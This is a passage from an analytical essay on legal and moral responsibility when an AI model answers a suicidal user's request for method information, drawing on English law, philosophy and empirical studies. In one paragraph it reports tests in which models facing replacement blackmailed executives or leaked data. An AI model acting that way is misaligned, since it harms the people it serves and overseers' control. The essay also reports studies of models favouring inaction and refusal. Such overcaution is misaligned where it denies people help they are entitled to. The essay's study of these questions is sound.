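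Quinn's and Woollard's arguments make this problem sharper, because both rest on a person's authority over their own body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the right against harm has to include the words "unless one wishes to be harmed". Without them, harming someone who asked for it would be as wrong as harming someone who did not, and the right would give its holder no special say. So a competent adult who asks for method information appears to have given up the right that makes doing harm hard to justify. A defender of autonomy can add that withholding the information for the adult's own good treats them as unable to run their own life. Diane Pretty, whose mind was clear and whose reasons were not going to change, is the kind of person this argument is about.

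However, authority over one's own body does not extend to other people. In Foot's terms, a right to non-interference does not include a right to someone else's services, and Woollard would regard a general duty to supply them as an imposition on the helper. So a person's autonomy at most gives others permission to answer, and someone who declines has not overridden anyone's choice.

The main reply to the autonomy argument is that suicidal crises are often brief and can impair judgement, so a request made during one may not reflect what the person wants most of the time. In that case the decision is not free and deliberate in Hart and Honoré's sense, and the consent is not valid for the same reason. Respect for the person's authority over their life would then favour waiting, because death would prevent them from reconsidering and they can usually repeat the request later if their wish is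 settled.

This reply is a stronger argument against answering a stranger than against answering someone like Mrs Pretty. She was losing the ability to act, so delay would harm her, and nobody suggested that she was in a passing crisis. A person who knew her well and still refused would need another reason, such as the law lords' concern about what an exception would mean for others. But someone who cannot tell which kind of person is asking has good reason to be more afraid of the irreversible mistake, which is helping someone in a passing crisis.

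### The four replies

If we judge an assistant's reply in the late-night conversation as we would a friend's, the five views imply the following about three of the four responses.

| View | Supplying the information | Bare refusal | Outside step without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Enables harm, or starts it if there was no plan | Forbears to prevent harm, and may fail in care or charity | Interferes, so needs a strong reason |
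| Rachels | Depends on motive and likely result | Same test, and "I only declined" is no defence | Same test |
| Quinn | Infringes a strong right, unless the user's consent is valid | Infringes at most a weaker right to help | Overrides the user's own say |
| Bennett | Hard to excuse, because easy to avoid | Also hard to excuse if staying was easy | Depends on the likely result |
| Woollard | May impose on the user, unless the user chose freely | Permissible if helping is costly, less so if it is cheap | Imposes on the user, unless they agreed |

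None of the five gives a reason to object to supportive withholding. It adds no means of harm, it gives the user some help, and the user can end the conversation at any time.

Whether supplying the information counts as doing, enabling or allowing harm makes less difference here than one might expect. Foot treats enabling as a kind of allowing, so her classification puts supplying the information closer to walking away than the law does. But her examples of permissible allowing involve a conflict, such as five other people who will drown if the rescuer stops to help one, whereas an assistant can withhold method information without sacrificing anyone. Its best excuse for answering is the user's consent, which it can rarely verify.

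A bare refusal still does less harm than answering, because it leaves the obstacle in place, but it is harder to defend when compared with continuing the conversation. The freedom to allow harm protects people from demands on their time, their belongings and sometimes their lives, and a tired friend at two in the morning has some claim to it. An assistant gives up nothing of that kind by sending another message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's related point that justifications which depend on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without subjective experiences. The provider does bear some burden, including the risk that a longer conversation goes badly. That is a reason to design the reply carefully, but it is much weaker than Bob's reason for driving to hospital.

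The outside step is the only one of the three cautious replies that can wrong the user by interfering with them. A relative who learns of the danger, or a police officer who comes to the door, intrudes on something the user may have wanted to keep private. Unless the user has nominated a trusted contact, the provider would need a reason strong enough to override the user's wishes. An immediate danger to life could be enough, but a single ambiguous sentence probably would not be.

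## Where does the comparison between a person's act and a model's output fail?

The law and the philosophy are easy to apply if we judge an assistant's reply as we would a friend's, but an assistant differs from a friend in at least six ways that affect the result. Most of these differences complicate the comparison without invalidating it. The most serious difference concerns intent, because English law punishes a person who means to help, and it is hard to identify such a person when software wrote the reply.

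### A refusal is also an output

A friend can decline to help by leaving a message unread until morning, but an assistant produces something in response to every message, so its provider cannot say that it did nothing. Even a refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a sentence that the provider's system generates and a person in distress reads. A blank screen or an error message would also have some effect on them.

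*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Claude, when given moral dilemmas, occasionally declined to choose and replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard follow-up telling the model to pick one of the options. The follow-up makes sense in an experiment, but a suicidal user who receives the same refusal has already been given an answer.

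Like a model, a friend who is asked a direct question has no neutral option, because silence and "no" are both responses. English law can handle this because the assisting offences depend on whether the conduct could help the other person, and a refusal gives them no method information whether we call it an act or an omission. The only consequence for the model's provider is that it cannot claim to stay uninvolved by refusing.

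Calling something an omission also requires a baseline. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines inaction as leaving the "default trajectory" unchanged, meaning what would happen if the person did not step in. In one of its examples, a driver has hit a deer and a friend is ready to end its suffering. A driver who does nothing leaves the deer alive and in pain if the friend is waiting for permission, but lets it die if the friend will go ahead unless stopped. Circumstances usually settle the default for a person, whereas an assistant's provider sets it in advance by deciding whether a message about suicide normally leads to a refusal, a longer conversation or a human reviewer, so the provider can hardly say afterwards that the default would have happened anyway.

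### Does a model intend anything?

The offence in the Suicide Act requires "a person" who intends to encourage or assist. According to the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Where an offence requires a state of mind, the court must ask whether a relevant person had it, not whether the system did. According to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*, the Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the same premise about legal personality in its work on civil claims.

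Baroness Kidron told the House of Lords in March 2026 that "the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person", which in practice leaves no perpetrator to pursue, as Parallel Parliament records. Florida's Attorney General met the same obstacle when investigating whether OpenAI was criminally liable over a mass shooting. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the Attorney General as saying that "if that bot were a person" it would face a murder charge.

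A model might still have something like intent that the law ignores. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) concludes that generative models have no mental states amounting to intentions, and notes that ChatGPT denies having any when asked. The denial is poor evidence, because a company can train its model to describe itself either way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in these systems. It also addresses an ambiguity in the word "intentionality", which philosophers use to mean being about something. On one theory, a model's sentences have this property because the model produces them using a link between its internal states and the world. Even if that theory is right, a sentence can be about suicide without anyone having had a purpose in producing it.

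However, models do behave as if they had goals. The Law Commission describes tests in which models worked for a fictitious company and then learned that it planned to replace them or had changed its objectives. Some blackmailed executives or leaked information to competitors, even when told not to. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using such goal-directed behaviour as a proxy for a guilty mind. It points out that courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, by combining what their employees did and knew.

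This is a good reply to the objection that the comparison fails simply because a model has no mind. Under such a test, an assistant that explained a method after the user had disclosed a wish to die might well count as intending to help, since Woolf held in *Able* that a helper can intend to assist without wanting a death. But the analogy with companies is weaker in England, where a company is generally guilty only if a particular person's acts and state of mind count as its own. The proxy would replace the human state of mind that English courts look for.

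### Looking for a person behind the reply

Section 2A of the Suicide Act, as worded in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, extends the offence to someone who "arranges for a person (D2)" to do the helpful act. Software is not a person, so deploying a model does not bring a provider within those words. Parliament used similar wording, "arranges for another person", in section 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which deals with serious self-harm, although peers had debated chatbots at length during its passage.

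This gap may matter less than it seems. Someone who set up a machine to post the Voluntary Euthanasia Society's booklet to every enquirer would be distributing it themselves, not through a second person. If an assistant is a tool in the same sense, the provider performs the act directly and section 2A is not needed. The prosecution would still have to prove an intent to encourage or assist suicide, and the provider's staff normally intend the opposite.

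Woolf faced a related problem with the society, which was an unincorporated association and could not commit the offence. The prosecution would have had to prove the intention of the individual who supplied the booklet. A provider that is a company can commit offences, and section 250 of the 2026 Act has made this easier to prove. Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that the rule previously covered only certain economic crimes. The rule still requires a senior manager to be guilty of the offence.

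The Law Commission gives an example in which nobody might have the mental state an offence requires. A company hands all its communications with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements are more persuasive and starts making them. No employee checks the messages or knows what is in them. The relevant offence can be committed recklessly as well as knowingly, but the Commission still thought it might be difficult to prove. Assisting suicide requires intent, so a provider that was only reckless about its safeguards would not commit that offence.

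*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses Ashton's argument for basing developers' criminal liability on "oblique or indirect intent", an idea the paper connects with Jeremy Bentham. Roughly, a person indirectly intends a result that they don't want but know will come with what they do. A provider with a very large number of users may be almost certain that its safeguards will fail for somebody. But on Woolf's approach that would not be enough, since his ordinary distributor foresees much the same without intending to assist anyone. Foreseeing harm among unknown customers is closer to negligence, for which the provider might have to pay damages.

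A prosecutor would also have to say which act was the crime. The Law Commission lists seven steps in developing and running an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use, and a different organisation may be responsible for each.

| Candidate act | Who does it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The developer's staff | It makes possible an enormous range of replies, and the staff do not intend this one |
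| Configuring the product | The provider, or a business using its model | Staff decide how to treat kinds of request, but seldom want to help with suicide |
| Generating the reply | Software, with no human present | The reply contains the information, but nobody has read it |

Configuration is the most plausible of these. Suppose someone sets up an assistant to explain suicide methods to anyone who asks, intending to assist their suicide. The existing offence would probably cover that person, because they have the necessary intent. It does not require them to know who the users will be, or any user to attempt suicide. It would not cover an ordinary provider that tried to prevent such replies and failed.

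The Law Commission does not assume that every such gap needs filling, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. Baroness Kidron thought this one did, and her amendments would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, including, for users under 18, instructions for suicide. The Lords approved them, but the government preferred to regulate. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes the power ministers received instead, which lets them extend the Online Safety Act to AI-generated content. Both approaches focus on the product, so neither requires finding an intention behind a particular reply.

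The lack of intent is therefore a serious obstacle to convicting a provider, but it matters less when deciding what an assistant should say, because a provider can prevent a harmful reply without first working out who would have been guilty.

### One decision for everyone who asks

Mr Pretty had to decide about one woman, whom he had known for many years, but a provider decides in advance how its assistant will respond to everyone who asks a certain kind of question. The provider's position is closer to that of the society's committee, which had to choose an age limit and a waiting period for thousands of members, or that of the law lords, who worried about what an exception for Mrs Pretty would mean for other people.

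Some considerations that excuse an individual, such as a husband's compassion, do not apply to a model's output. A company cannot feel compassion in advance for each of its users, and a rule designed for the most sympathetic users would also apply to people in a passing crisis who described themselves the same way. The relative size of these two groups matters for a policy in a way it did not for Mr Pretty.

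A model's mistakes also spread differently from a person's. A friend who misjudges a conversation harms one person, but a badly trained model can repeat the same mistake in every similar conversation until someone notices. The provider can then correct it for everybody at once.

People follow policies too, so this difference can be exaggerated. A helpline volunteer follows a rule about whether to explain a method, rather than deciding afresh with each caller. A provider's policy can also require the assistant to ask about safety, and to respond differently to someone who has mentioned a plan than to someone who is writing an essay. So the better comparison is with a person who works under an organisation's rules, and whose employer is responsible for making those rules sensible.

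For the provider, however, acting and omitting are hard to tell apart. A company that releases a model which sometimes gives out method information has, in the same decision, supplied a dangerous product and failed to add a safeguard. Baroness Kidron's amendment on terrorist content included both, with one offence of supplying a chatbot that produces the content and another of identifying the risk and not acting to reduce it. A provider that finds such a fault and leaves it alone cannot compare itself to a stranger who fails to act, because the product is its own.

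### A mass product that answers one person

Woolf contrasted distributing the booklet generally with supplying it to a member who had written to say that they intended to kill themselves. An assistant does both at once, because millions of people can use the same product, as with a booklet on general sale, but each receives text that the model composes in response to what they disclosed.

A technology-law scholar writing in Worldcrunch describes how older internet services divided the work between a search engine that found a page, a host that stored it and an author who wrote it. American law gave search engines and hosts wide protection because the words belonged to the author. A chatbot can do all three jobs, and the scholar argues that it is reasonable to treat it as the responsible speaker when it acts as a confidant. A chatbot that only finds and cites pages has a better claim to the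 old protection.

In Woolf's example, the sender was guilty because they knew what the letter said. With an assistant, software processes the user's message and composes the answer, and the provider's staff may know nothing about either. The provider can fairly say that its staff have only the general knowledge of an ordinary distributor, and that may protect them from conviction. But it does not justify answering as though the user had disclosed nothing, because the disclosure is in the same conversation and the model is already using it to compose a relevant reply.

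Some providers monitor conversations and pass some of them to human reviewers, as OpenAI does for its trusted-contact feature. Once a reviewer has read the messages, someone at the company knows what the user wrote. A reviewer who then let the assistant keep supplying method information would not necessarily intend to help the user self-harm, but the company could no longer compare itself to a shop with anonymous customers.

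Tailoring also makes the information more useful. The society's readers had to work out for themselves whether anything in the booklet applied to them, and they could not ask questions. An assistant can adapt its explanation to the user's circumstances and resolve their doubts one by one, much as a knowledgeable acquaintance could. A personal explanation could therefore do more than a general one to weaken the deterrents that Woolf described, ignorance and the fear of failure.

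### What a friend can see and do

A friend in the same room can notice that someone has been drinking, take the car keys and stay until morning. If the person stops talking, the friend can tell that something is wrong. Most assistants have only the user's messages to go on. If the user closes the window, the assistant cannot tell whether they have gone to bed or are in danger, and it will usually do nothing until another message arrives.

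Because of these limits, nobody can blame an assistant for failing to comfort someone in person. The limits also make it riskier for an assistant to grant a request, because it has fewer ways than a person has to check whether the user is calm, sober or telling the truth, and no way to intervene if it has guessed wrong.

A helpline volunteer is a fairer comparison than a friend. Like an assistant, the volunteer cannot see the caller and may never learn what happened afterwards, yet we don't conclude that the call was pointless or that explaining a method would have been just as good. Assistants also have the advantages of being available at any hour and not getting tired. In Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, a person with lived experience says that chatbots feel much more accessible than expensive therapy or a long NHS waiting list.

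But an assistant that keeps replying may not be supporting the user as a volunteer would. Samaritans warns that safeguards can weaken during long conversations, so that users see method information or, in some cases, receive encouragement. A volunteer who has listened for two hours usually understands the caller better than at the start. A provider cannot assume that a long conversation improves its model's replies in the same way, and has to test whether the hundredth reply is as safe as the first.

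### Do models prefer inaction?

People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. If models share it, they may favour doing nothing for reasons unrelated to the user's welfare.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and did so more than people did. The first of their four studies comparing models with people used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, which set the greater good against a moral rule and included whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against a group's interests. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo,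 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes how people and models answered questions about helping others, including one about a person who hates a job that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

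A second study, with 474 people, repeated the result and found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum. The gap between "yes" and "no" in that study averaged 4.6 percentage points for people, and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

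Omission bias in language models seems to come from training them to behave as users and companies think a chatbot should, rather than from the human writing they learn from. In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases in the one fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the one that had only been through the initial training on text or the one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from a single family of models, so other companies' training may have different effects.

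Lee and colleagues have since tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. Each pair offers the same two outcomes but reverses which one follows from doing nothing, as in the example of the deer. A model that answers "no" to both questions has preferred inaction whatever the result. The 13 models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17.9%. GPT-4o, which had been in the earlier study, had the lowest rate. In each of three model families, the larger version was less biased than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, for instance, the rate fell from 49% to 11%.

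These rates are probably higher than a random set of dilemmas would produce, because the researchers selected scenarios on which moral theories disagreed. For the eight models in their main test, the average rate was 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set. The researchers also did not test people on the same scenarios, so the results cannot show whether the newer models are still more biased than humans.

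Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the average rate among the eight models from 30% to 14%. But the opposite error, choosing to intervene in both versions, rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the improvement was a shift from one bias to the other. Asking for a tentative answer first and then for the best argument against it raised the rate to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" may use its later reasoning to justify that answer.

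Tests that force a model to answer yes or no raise a more basic doubt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and argued that some earlier conclusions could not stand. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the yes–no bias on a much larger scale, with 1.35 million trials on ten models and 20 dilemmas, some about assisted dying. The study varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels separately.

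With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Almost all of it came from favouring the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, looked nearly unbiased on the usual test but tended to endorse whatever the question proposed. When Huang let the models state their decisions in free text and had other models classify them, the results agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each option was.

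An assistant in a late-night conversation writes free text too, so the yes–no results are weak evidence of what it would do there. But Huang did not test whether omission bias also disappears in free text. None of these experiments involved a user in crisis, and Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues did not examine how advice affected the people who received it.

A preference for inaction could help an assistant withhold method information, as its provider wants, but it could also discourage the actions that supportive withholding requires. If one worried woman asks whether she should ring her brother's doctor, and another asks whether she should leave her brother alone, a model biased towards inaction might tell the first not to ring and the second not to interfere. Nobody has shown that current assistants do this, but it would be easy to test with paired questions. Until someone runs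 that test, it would be unwise to treat a model's judgement that refusing is safer as independent support for a rule that favours refusing.

### Where the comparison holds

An assistant is close enough to a person for the comparison to be useful in two respects. It can fit an explanation to the person asking, and the user may have told it what the explanation is for. These features distinguish Woolf's supplier who has read the letter from a shop selling to the public. They do not depend on the model having a mind, because they concern the content of the reply and the information available when the model wrote it.

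The comparison becomes closer still when an assistant can carry out tasks. The Law Commission describes AI agents that break a goal into steps and complete them with little or no human involvement. An agent asked to arrange a holiday might choose a destination, book flights and a hotel, and put the boarding passes on the user's phone. An agent that spends money or sends a parcel is plainly acting, whereas it is hard to separate informing someone from acting for them when an assistant supplies only words.

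If an assistant tells someone in Debbie Purdy's position what the law says in the country she is thinking of travelling to, it is giving the kind of legal information that the CPS policy permits. If it books the journey knowing its purpose, it is doing part of what her husband would have done. An assistant could also refuse to explain a method and still help with one by ordering what the user had already decided to buy. A safeguard that checks only the text of replies would miss this, so a provider has to check actions as well.

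An assistant that carries out tasks can also make real omissions. Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to place an order on Thursday, then reveals on Wednesday night that they intend to use what it buys to end their life. If the assistant does nothing, the order goes ahead. In Lee and colleagues' terms this is inaction, but the assistant has still supplied the means. The reasoning in *Miller* fits well, since the danger comes from something the assistant itself set in motion. Cancelling the order would also be easier to justify than most ways of interfering with a user, because the assistant would only be withdrawing its own help, like the doctor in *Bland* who stops their own treatment. Blocking a purchase that the user was making alone would need a stronger reason.

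Agents create a difficulty that a single human helper does not. The Law Commission expects them to deal increasingly with other agents, so an assistant that has been told about the user's wish to die may pass an innocent-looking purchase to a second agent. The second agent has no reason to refuse, and the first has not bought anything. Together they have everything that Woolf's guilty supplier had, so there is good reason to require the first agent to stop the purchase or pass on a warning with it.

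An assistant that can send messages or make calls can do more of what a friend does. If a user has named an emergency contact and given the assistant permission to reach them, the assistant can no longer be excused for having no way to call for help. Failing to contact that person in an emergency would then be an omission in the ordinary sense, and the provider would have to explain why its assistant continued the conversation without doing so.

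## Does withholding method information protect people, and can refusal harm them?

A person can be guilty of assisting suicide in England even if nobody attempts it, so a court need not decide whether the help made a death more likely. A provider needs to answer that question when choosing how its assistant should reply. Withholding method information would achieve little if refused users found it elsewhere and were no safer, and a refusal could do harm if it drove people away from help. Researchers have a good deal of evidence about access to methods, mostly from physical barriers, books and newspapers, but they know much less about how a refusal affects the user.

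### Making a method harder to use

Governments and local authorities sometimes use laws or physical changes to make a method of suicide harder to use, which public-health researchers call *means restriction*. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies from 32 countries. Several kinds of restriction reduced deaths by the restricted method. In the better studies of one kind of national ban, those deaths fell by 28% to 61%, and the overall suicide rate fell by 7% to 45%.

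The quality of this evidence is mixed. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they excluded. Some reviews also relied on the same few studies, so ten reviews that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Most of the studies were observational, and something other than the restriction may have changed at the same time.

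People sometimes seem to switch to another method when one is restricted, but reviewers found no overall evidence of a shift across the restrictions they examined. After one of these changes, which made a common method much less dangerous, deaths by that method fell in all 13 countries with usable figures, while deaths by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three.

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people switched to other sites when access to public places where suicides had been frequent was restricted. It identified 17 studies and pooled 16. Deaths fell by 91% at sites where the authorities had restricted access. Deaths at similar sites nearby hardly changed, but the estimate was imprecise, ranging from a 28% fall to a 38% rise. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers had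 found more deaths elsewhere, but that result came mainly from a study of one city, whose researchers found no such increase after a longer follow-up.

Too and colleagues could not detect a change in the total number of suicides. They estimated a 3% fall, with a plausible range from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. They suggest that the method used at these sites accounts for too few suicides, about 5% in some places, for a reduction at the sites to be detectable in the total. That is plausible, but the same figures are also consistent with some people having died in another way.

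We can infer little about refusals from the size of these effects, because a barrier physically stops someone, while an assistant's refusal leaves every other source of information open. But people at a restricted site could usually have gone somewhere else, and many apparently did not, so the existence of alternatives does not show that an obstacle is useless.

### Spreading information about a method

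A book is more like an assistant, because it changes what people know but not what they can obtain. In 1991 a best-selling American book recommended two methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. In a 1993 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues examined deaths in New York City in the year after its publication. Suicides by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but neither suicides by other methods nor the overall suicide rate changed significantly.

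A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared suicides in 1991 with those in the year before. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose from 334 to 437 (30.8%), and deaths by the other rose from 3,143 to 3,314 (5.4%). Again, the total number of suicides did not change.

The book may have changed the method some people used without changing the number who died. If so, withholding the same information would have saved few lives or none. The figures cannot settle this, because a few hundred extra deaths would be hard to see in a national total, and death counts do not show who had read the book. The researchers wrote that their data supported the idea that the book influenced people's choice of method, but could not prove it.

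In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) found less reassuring results for three methods that had spread quickly, two in England and Wales during the twentieth century and one in Taiwan from 1999. The overall suicide rate rose by 23% to 71% in five of the six groups they compared, counting men and women separately. The exception was women in England and Wales during one of the periods, whose overall rate fell by 46% while the new method remained rare among them. Thomas and colleagues assumed that 30% of the deaths by the new methods would not otherwise have happened, based on the fall in suicides after an earlier restriction. On that assumption, there would have been 205 to 312 fewer suicides a year without the new methods.

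Information was only part of what changed in those periods, since people also needed access to the means. In Taiwan, suicide rates were already rising before the new method appeared and the economy was in recession. But a study of Taiwanese newspapers links the rise more closely to information. Each news item about the new method was associated with 16% more suicides by that method the next day, while reports about other methods had no such association. Newspapers later covered the new method less, but deaths remained high, perhaps because people already knew about it.

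This suggests that information is most harmful while few people know it. An assistant that repeats something widely known probably adds less risk than one that explains something unfamiliar or works out how a general fact applies to the user. The Taiwanese researchers did not study tailored advice, so this is an inference from their result.

Reporting suicides less may help prevent them. A scoping review of prevention strategies describes guidelines that the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up in mid-1987, asking newspapers to report suicides less or not at all. Suicides in the public setting that researchers studied in Vienna then fell by 75% and stayed low for five years. The reviewers cautioned that this does not confirm that the guidelines caused the fall, and one of the evaluations found no significant link between press reports and clusters of deaths.

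Publicity about a suicide can also have an effect even if it contains no instructions. Researchers call a rise in suicides after a publicised one the *Werther effect*. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three Korean celebrities* reports that South Korea's suicide rate rose significantly after the three deaths, especially among women and people aged 10 to 29. The rise was smaller than in studies from before South Korea introduced version 3.0 of its suicide reporting guidelines, although much online content did not follow the guidelines.

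### People who searched before an attempt

None of those studies shows what an individual did with the information. Biddle, Derges and colleagues asked people directly for *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (2018). Between 2014 and 2016 they interviewed 20 patients who had come to two hospitals in south-west England after harming themselves, and 13 young adults from a long-running study of families in the same region. All 33 had used the internet in connection with suicide or self-harm.

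Such internet use is common and often accidental. *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm* (Mars, Heron and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 3,946 people aged 21 from the same study that Biddle and colleagues used to find their young adults, and 22.5% reported such use. About 12% had come across sites or chatrooms that discussed self-harm or suicide, and 8% had searched for information about self-harm.

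The young adults whom Biddle and colleagues interviewed mostly browsed without a clear purpose. They wanted to understand their feelings and find others who shared them, and about three-quarters had looked for help. Some came across method information while doing so. In contrast, three-quarters of the hospital patients had researched methods to plan an attempt. Many wanted facts rather than other people's stories, often because they had survived an earlier attempt. Six had bought something online to use in an attempt.

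These interviews support Woolf's view that ignorance deters people. Some patients abandoned a method after reading that it might be painful or go wrong, while others used what they had read in a later attempt. But the researchers interviewed only 33 people, whom they had selected because they used the internet in this way. The patients had survived, and people who die may search differently.

*Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey, of 696 British adults who had been in contact with specialist mental-health services and had been suicidal in the past year. Three-quarters had used the internet in connection with suicide, which included looking for support. Of these, 32.5% had attempted suicide during the year, compared with 9.2% of the others. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because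 the internet may have made some people worse, but people already at greater risk may also search more. Those who had used the internet in this way were also more likely to have told somebody about their suicidal thoughts (87.8% against 72.8%), so a person who searches has not necessarily stopped turning to other people.

### How much time there is

A refusal is more likely to protect someone if the danger soon passes. The main reply to the argument from autonomy was also that a suicidal crisis may be brief, and some direct evidence supports this. For *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009), researchers interviewed 82 patients in Austria within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt.

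Other researchers have found longer intervals or a wider spread. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, nearly a quarter of whom took more than two hours. ScienceAlert describes a study in which most patients acted either within five minutes of deciding or more than three hours later. For self-harm without a wish to die, *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* gives a typical interval of one to 30 minutes between the thought and the act.

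Yet many people plan for far longer. *The forever decision* (2024), a study based on interviews with survivors, describes a process that often lasts years and may include preparations long before an attempt. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that people who die by suicide have typically thought about it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts are less often fatal.

The disagreement is partly about when deliberation begins. Someone may think about suicide for years, feel better, and then act within minutes when the thoughts return. The Austrian patients described their latest episode, and those who had taken longer to act also had a stronger intention to die. Survivors may not be typical of people who die, and they may misremember how long they waited.

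For a user in a sudden crisis, a ten-minute delay in getting an answer could matter a great deal. Someone who has planned for months has time to look elsewhere, so withholding alone offers them less protection. They also have time to talk, but the survivors in *The forever decision* described few open conversations about wanting to die. Even in the Austrian study, where most patients were alone, 76.8% reported some contact with another person before the attempt. An assistant might be there in time to help, whereas the researchers concluded that professionals seldom would be, and that members of the public therefore need to know the signs and what to do.

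### Asking about suicide, and telling stories of coping

Supportive withholding includes asking whether the user is safe, and people have long worried that asking about suicide might encourage it. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* tested this by surveying patients repeatedly over four weeks. During the first two weeks, their suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe as they answered more surveys, and during the next two there was no significant relationship. The researchers found no evidence that repeated questions make suicidal thoughts worse, and said this agreed with earlier studies.

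A few patients gave negative feedback, and the researchers thought the effect might vary between people. They were also studying surveys that patients had agreed to answer, not questions from a chatbot. Still, there is little reason to worry about planting the idea in the late-night conversation described earlier, because the user has already said that they want to die. There is more reason to worry when a user has written only something ambiguous, and the assistant might then begin by asking how they are.

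An assistant could also tell the user about people who have survived a similar crisis. Researchers use the term *Papageno effect* for the idea that stories of coping can protect people. Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has another option. The Vienna guidelines did not test this idea, since they asked newspapers to print less about suicide rather than more about recovery.

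Biddle and colleagues' interviews provide a little evidence. Several of the young adults found hope in recovery stories or inspiring quotations they came across while browsing. One opened a page that seemed to promote suicide and found a sincere plea not to do it, which they thought was kind. They put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient who opened a similar page was annoyed, because they wanted facts and success rates, not support. A hopeful story may therefore help someone who is undecided more than someone with a plan, but two people's reactions are not enough to establish that.

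### What happens after a refusal

Clinicians have good reasons to regard a bare refusal as poor care. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a helpline number is not a safety plan, which a patient and clinician write together and which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep the means of suicide out of reach. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which referrals worked significantly better when a professional connected the patient directly to the next service than when they were only electronic. Showing someone a helpline number is more like an electronic referral.

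This does not show that a bare refusal makes anybody worse. Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, argue that it can in their opinion article *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They say that giving people a crisis number at the first mention of distress makes some feel ashamed or more hopeless and frustrates those who already know that helplines exist, but they do not say how often this happens.

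Many of the hospital patients in Biddle and colleagues' study had ignored help links and pop-ups while researching methods. One explained that help pointed in "completely the opposite direction" from the one they had chosen. A crisis number may therefore fail to reach the users in most danger, but these patients were describing links on web pages, not an assistant that had declined to answer them.

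A commenter on Miers and Yeh's article wrote that several therapists had been no help, and valued being able to tell an AI anything without being judged or reported. The commenter was worried about losing that conversation and was not describing a refusal, so such remarks should not be treated as a measure of how refused users feel.

None of these studies followed people after an assistant refused them, so they cannot show how many then rang a friend, searched elsewhere or attempted suicide. None compared a bare refusal with one that also offered support and counted how many users later sought help or harmed themselves. The studies of books and barriers cannot answer these questions either, because nobody in them asked for help and was refused.

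A provider could run part of the missing experiment by comparing two careful replies that both leave out method information, since giving that information to a random half of suicidal users would be indefensible. It could then ask consenting users how they felt the next day and whether they had contacted anyone. Deaths would be much harder to study, because a trial would need a very large number of participants to detect a difference. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

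### Thirty Replika users

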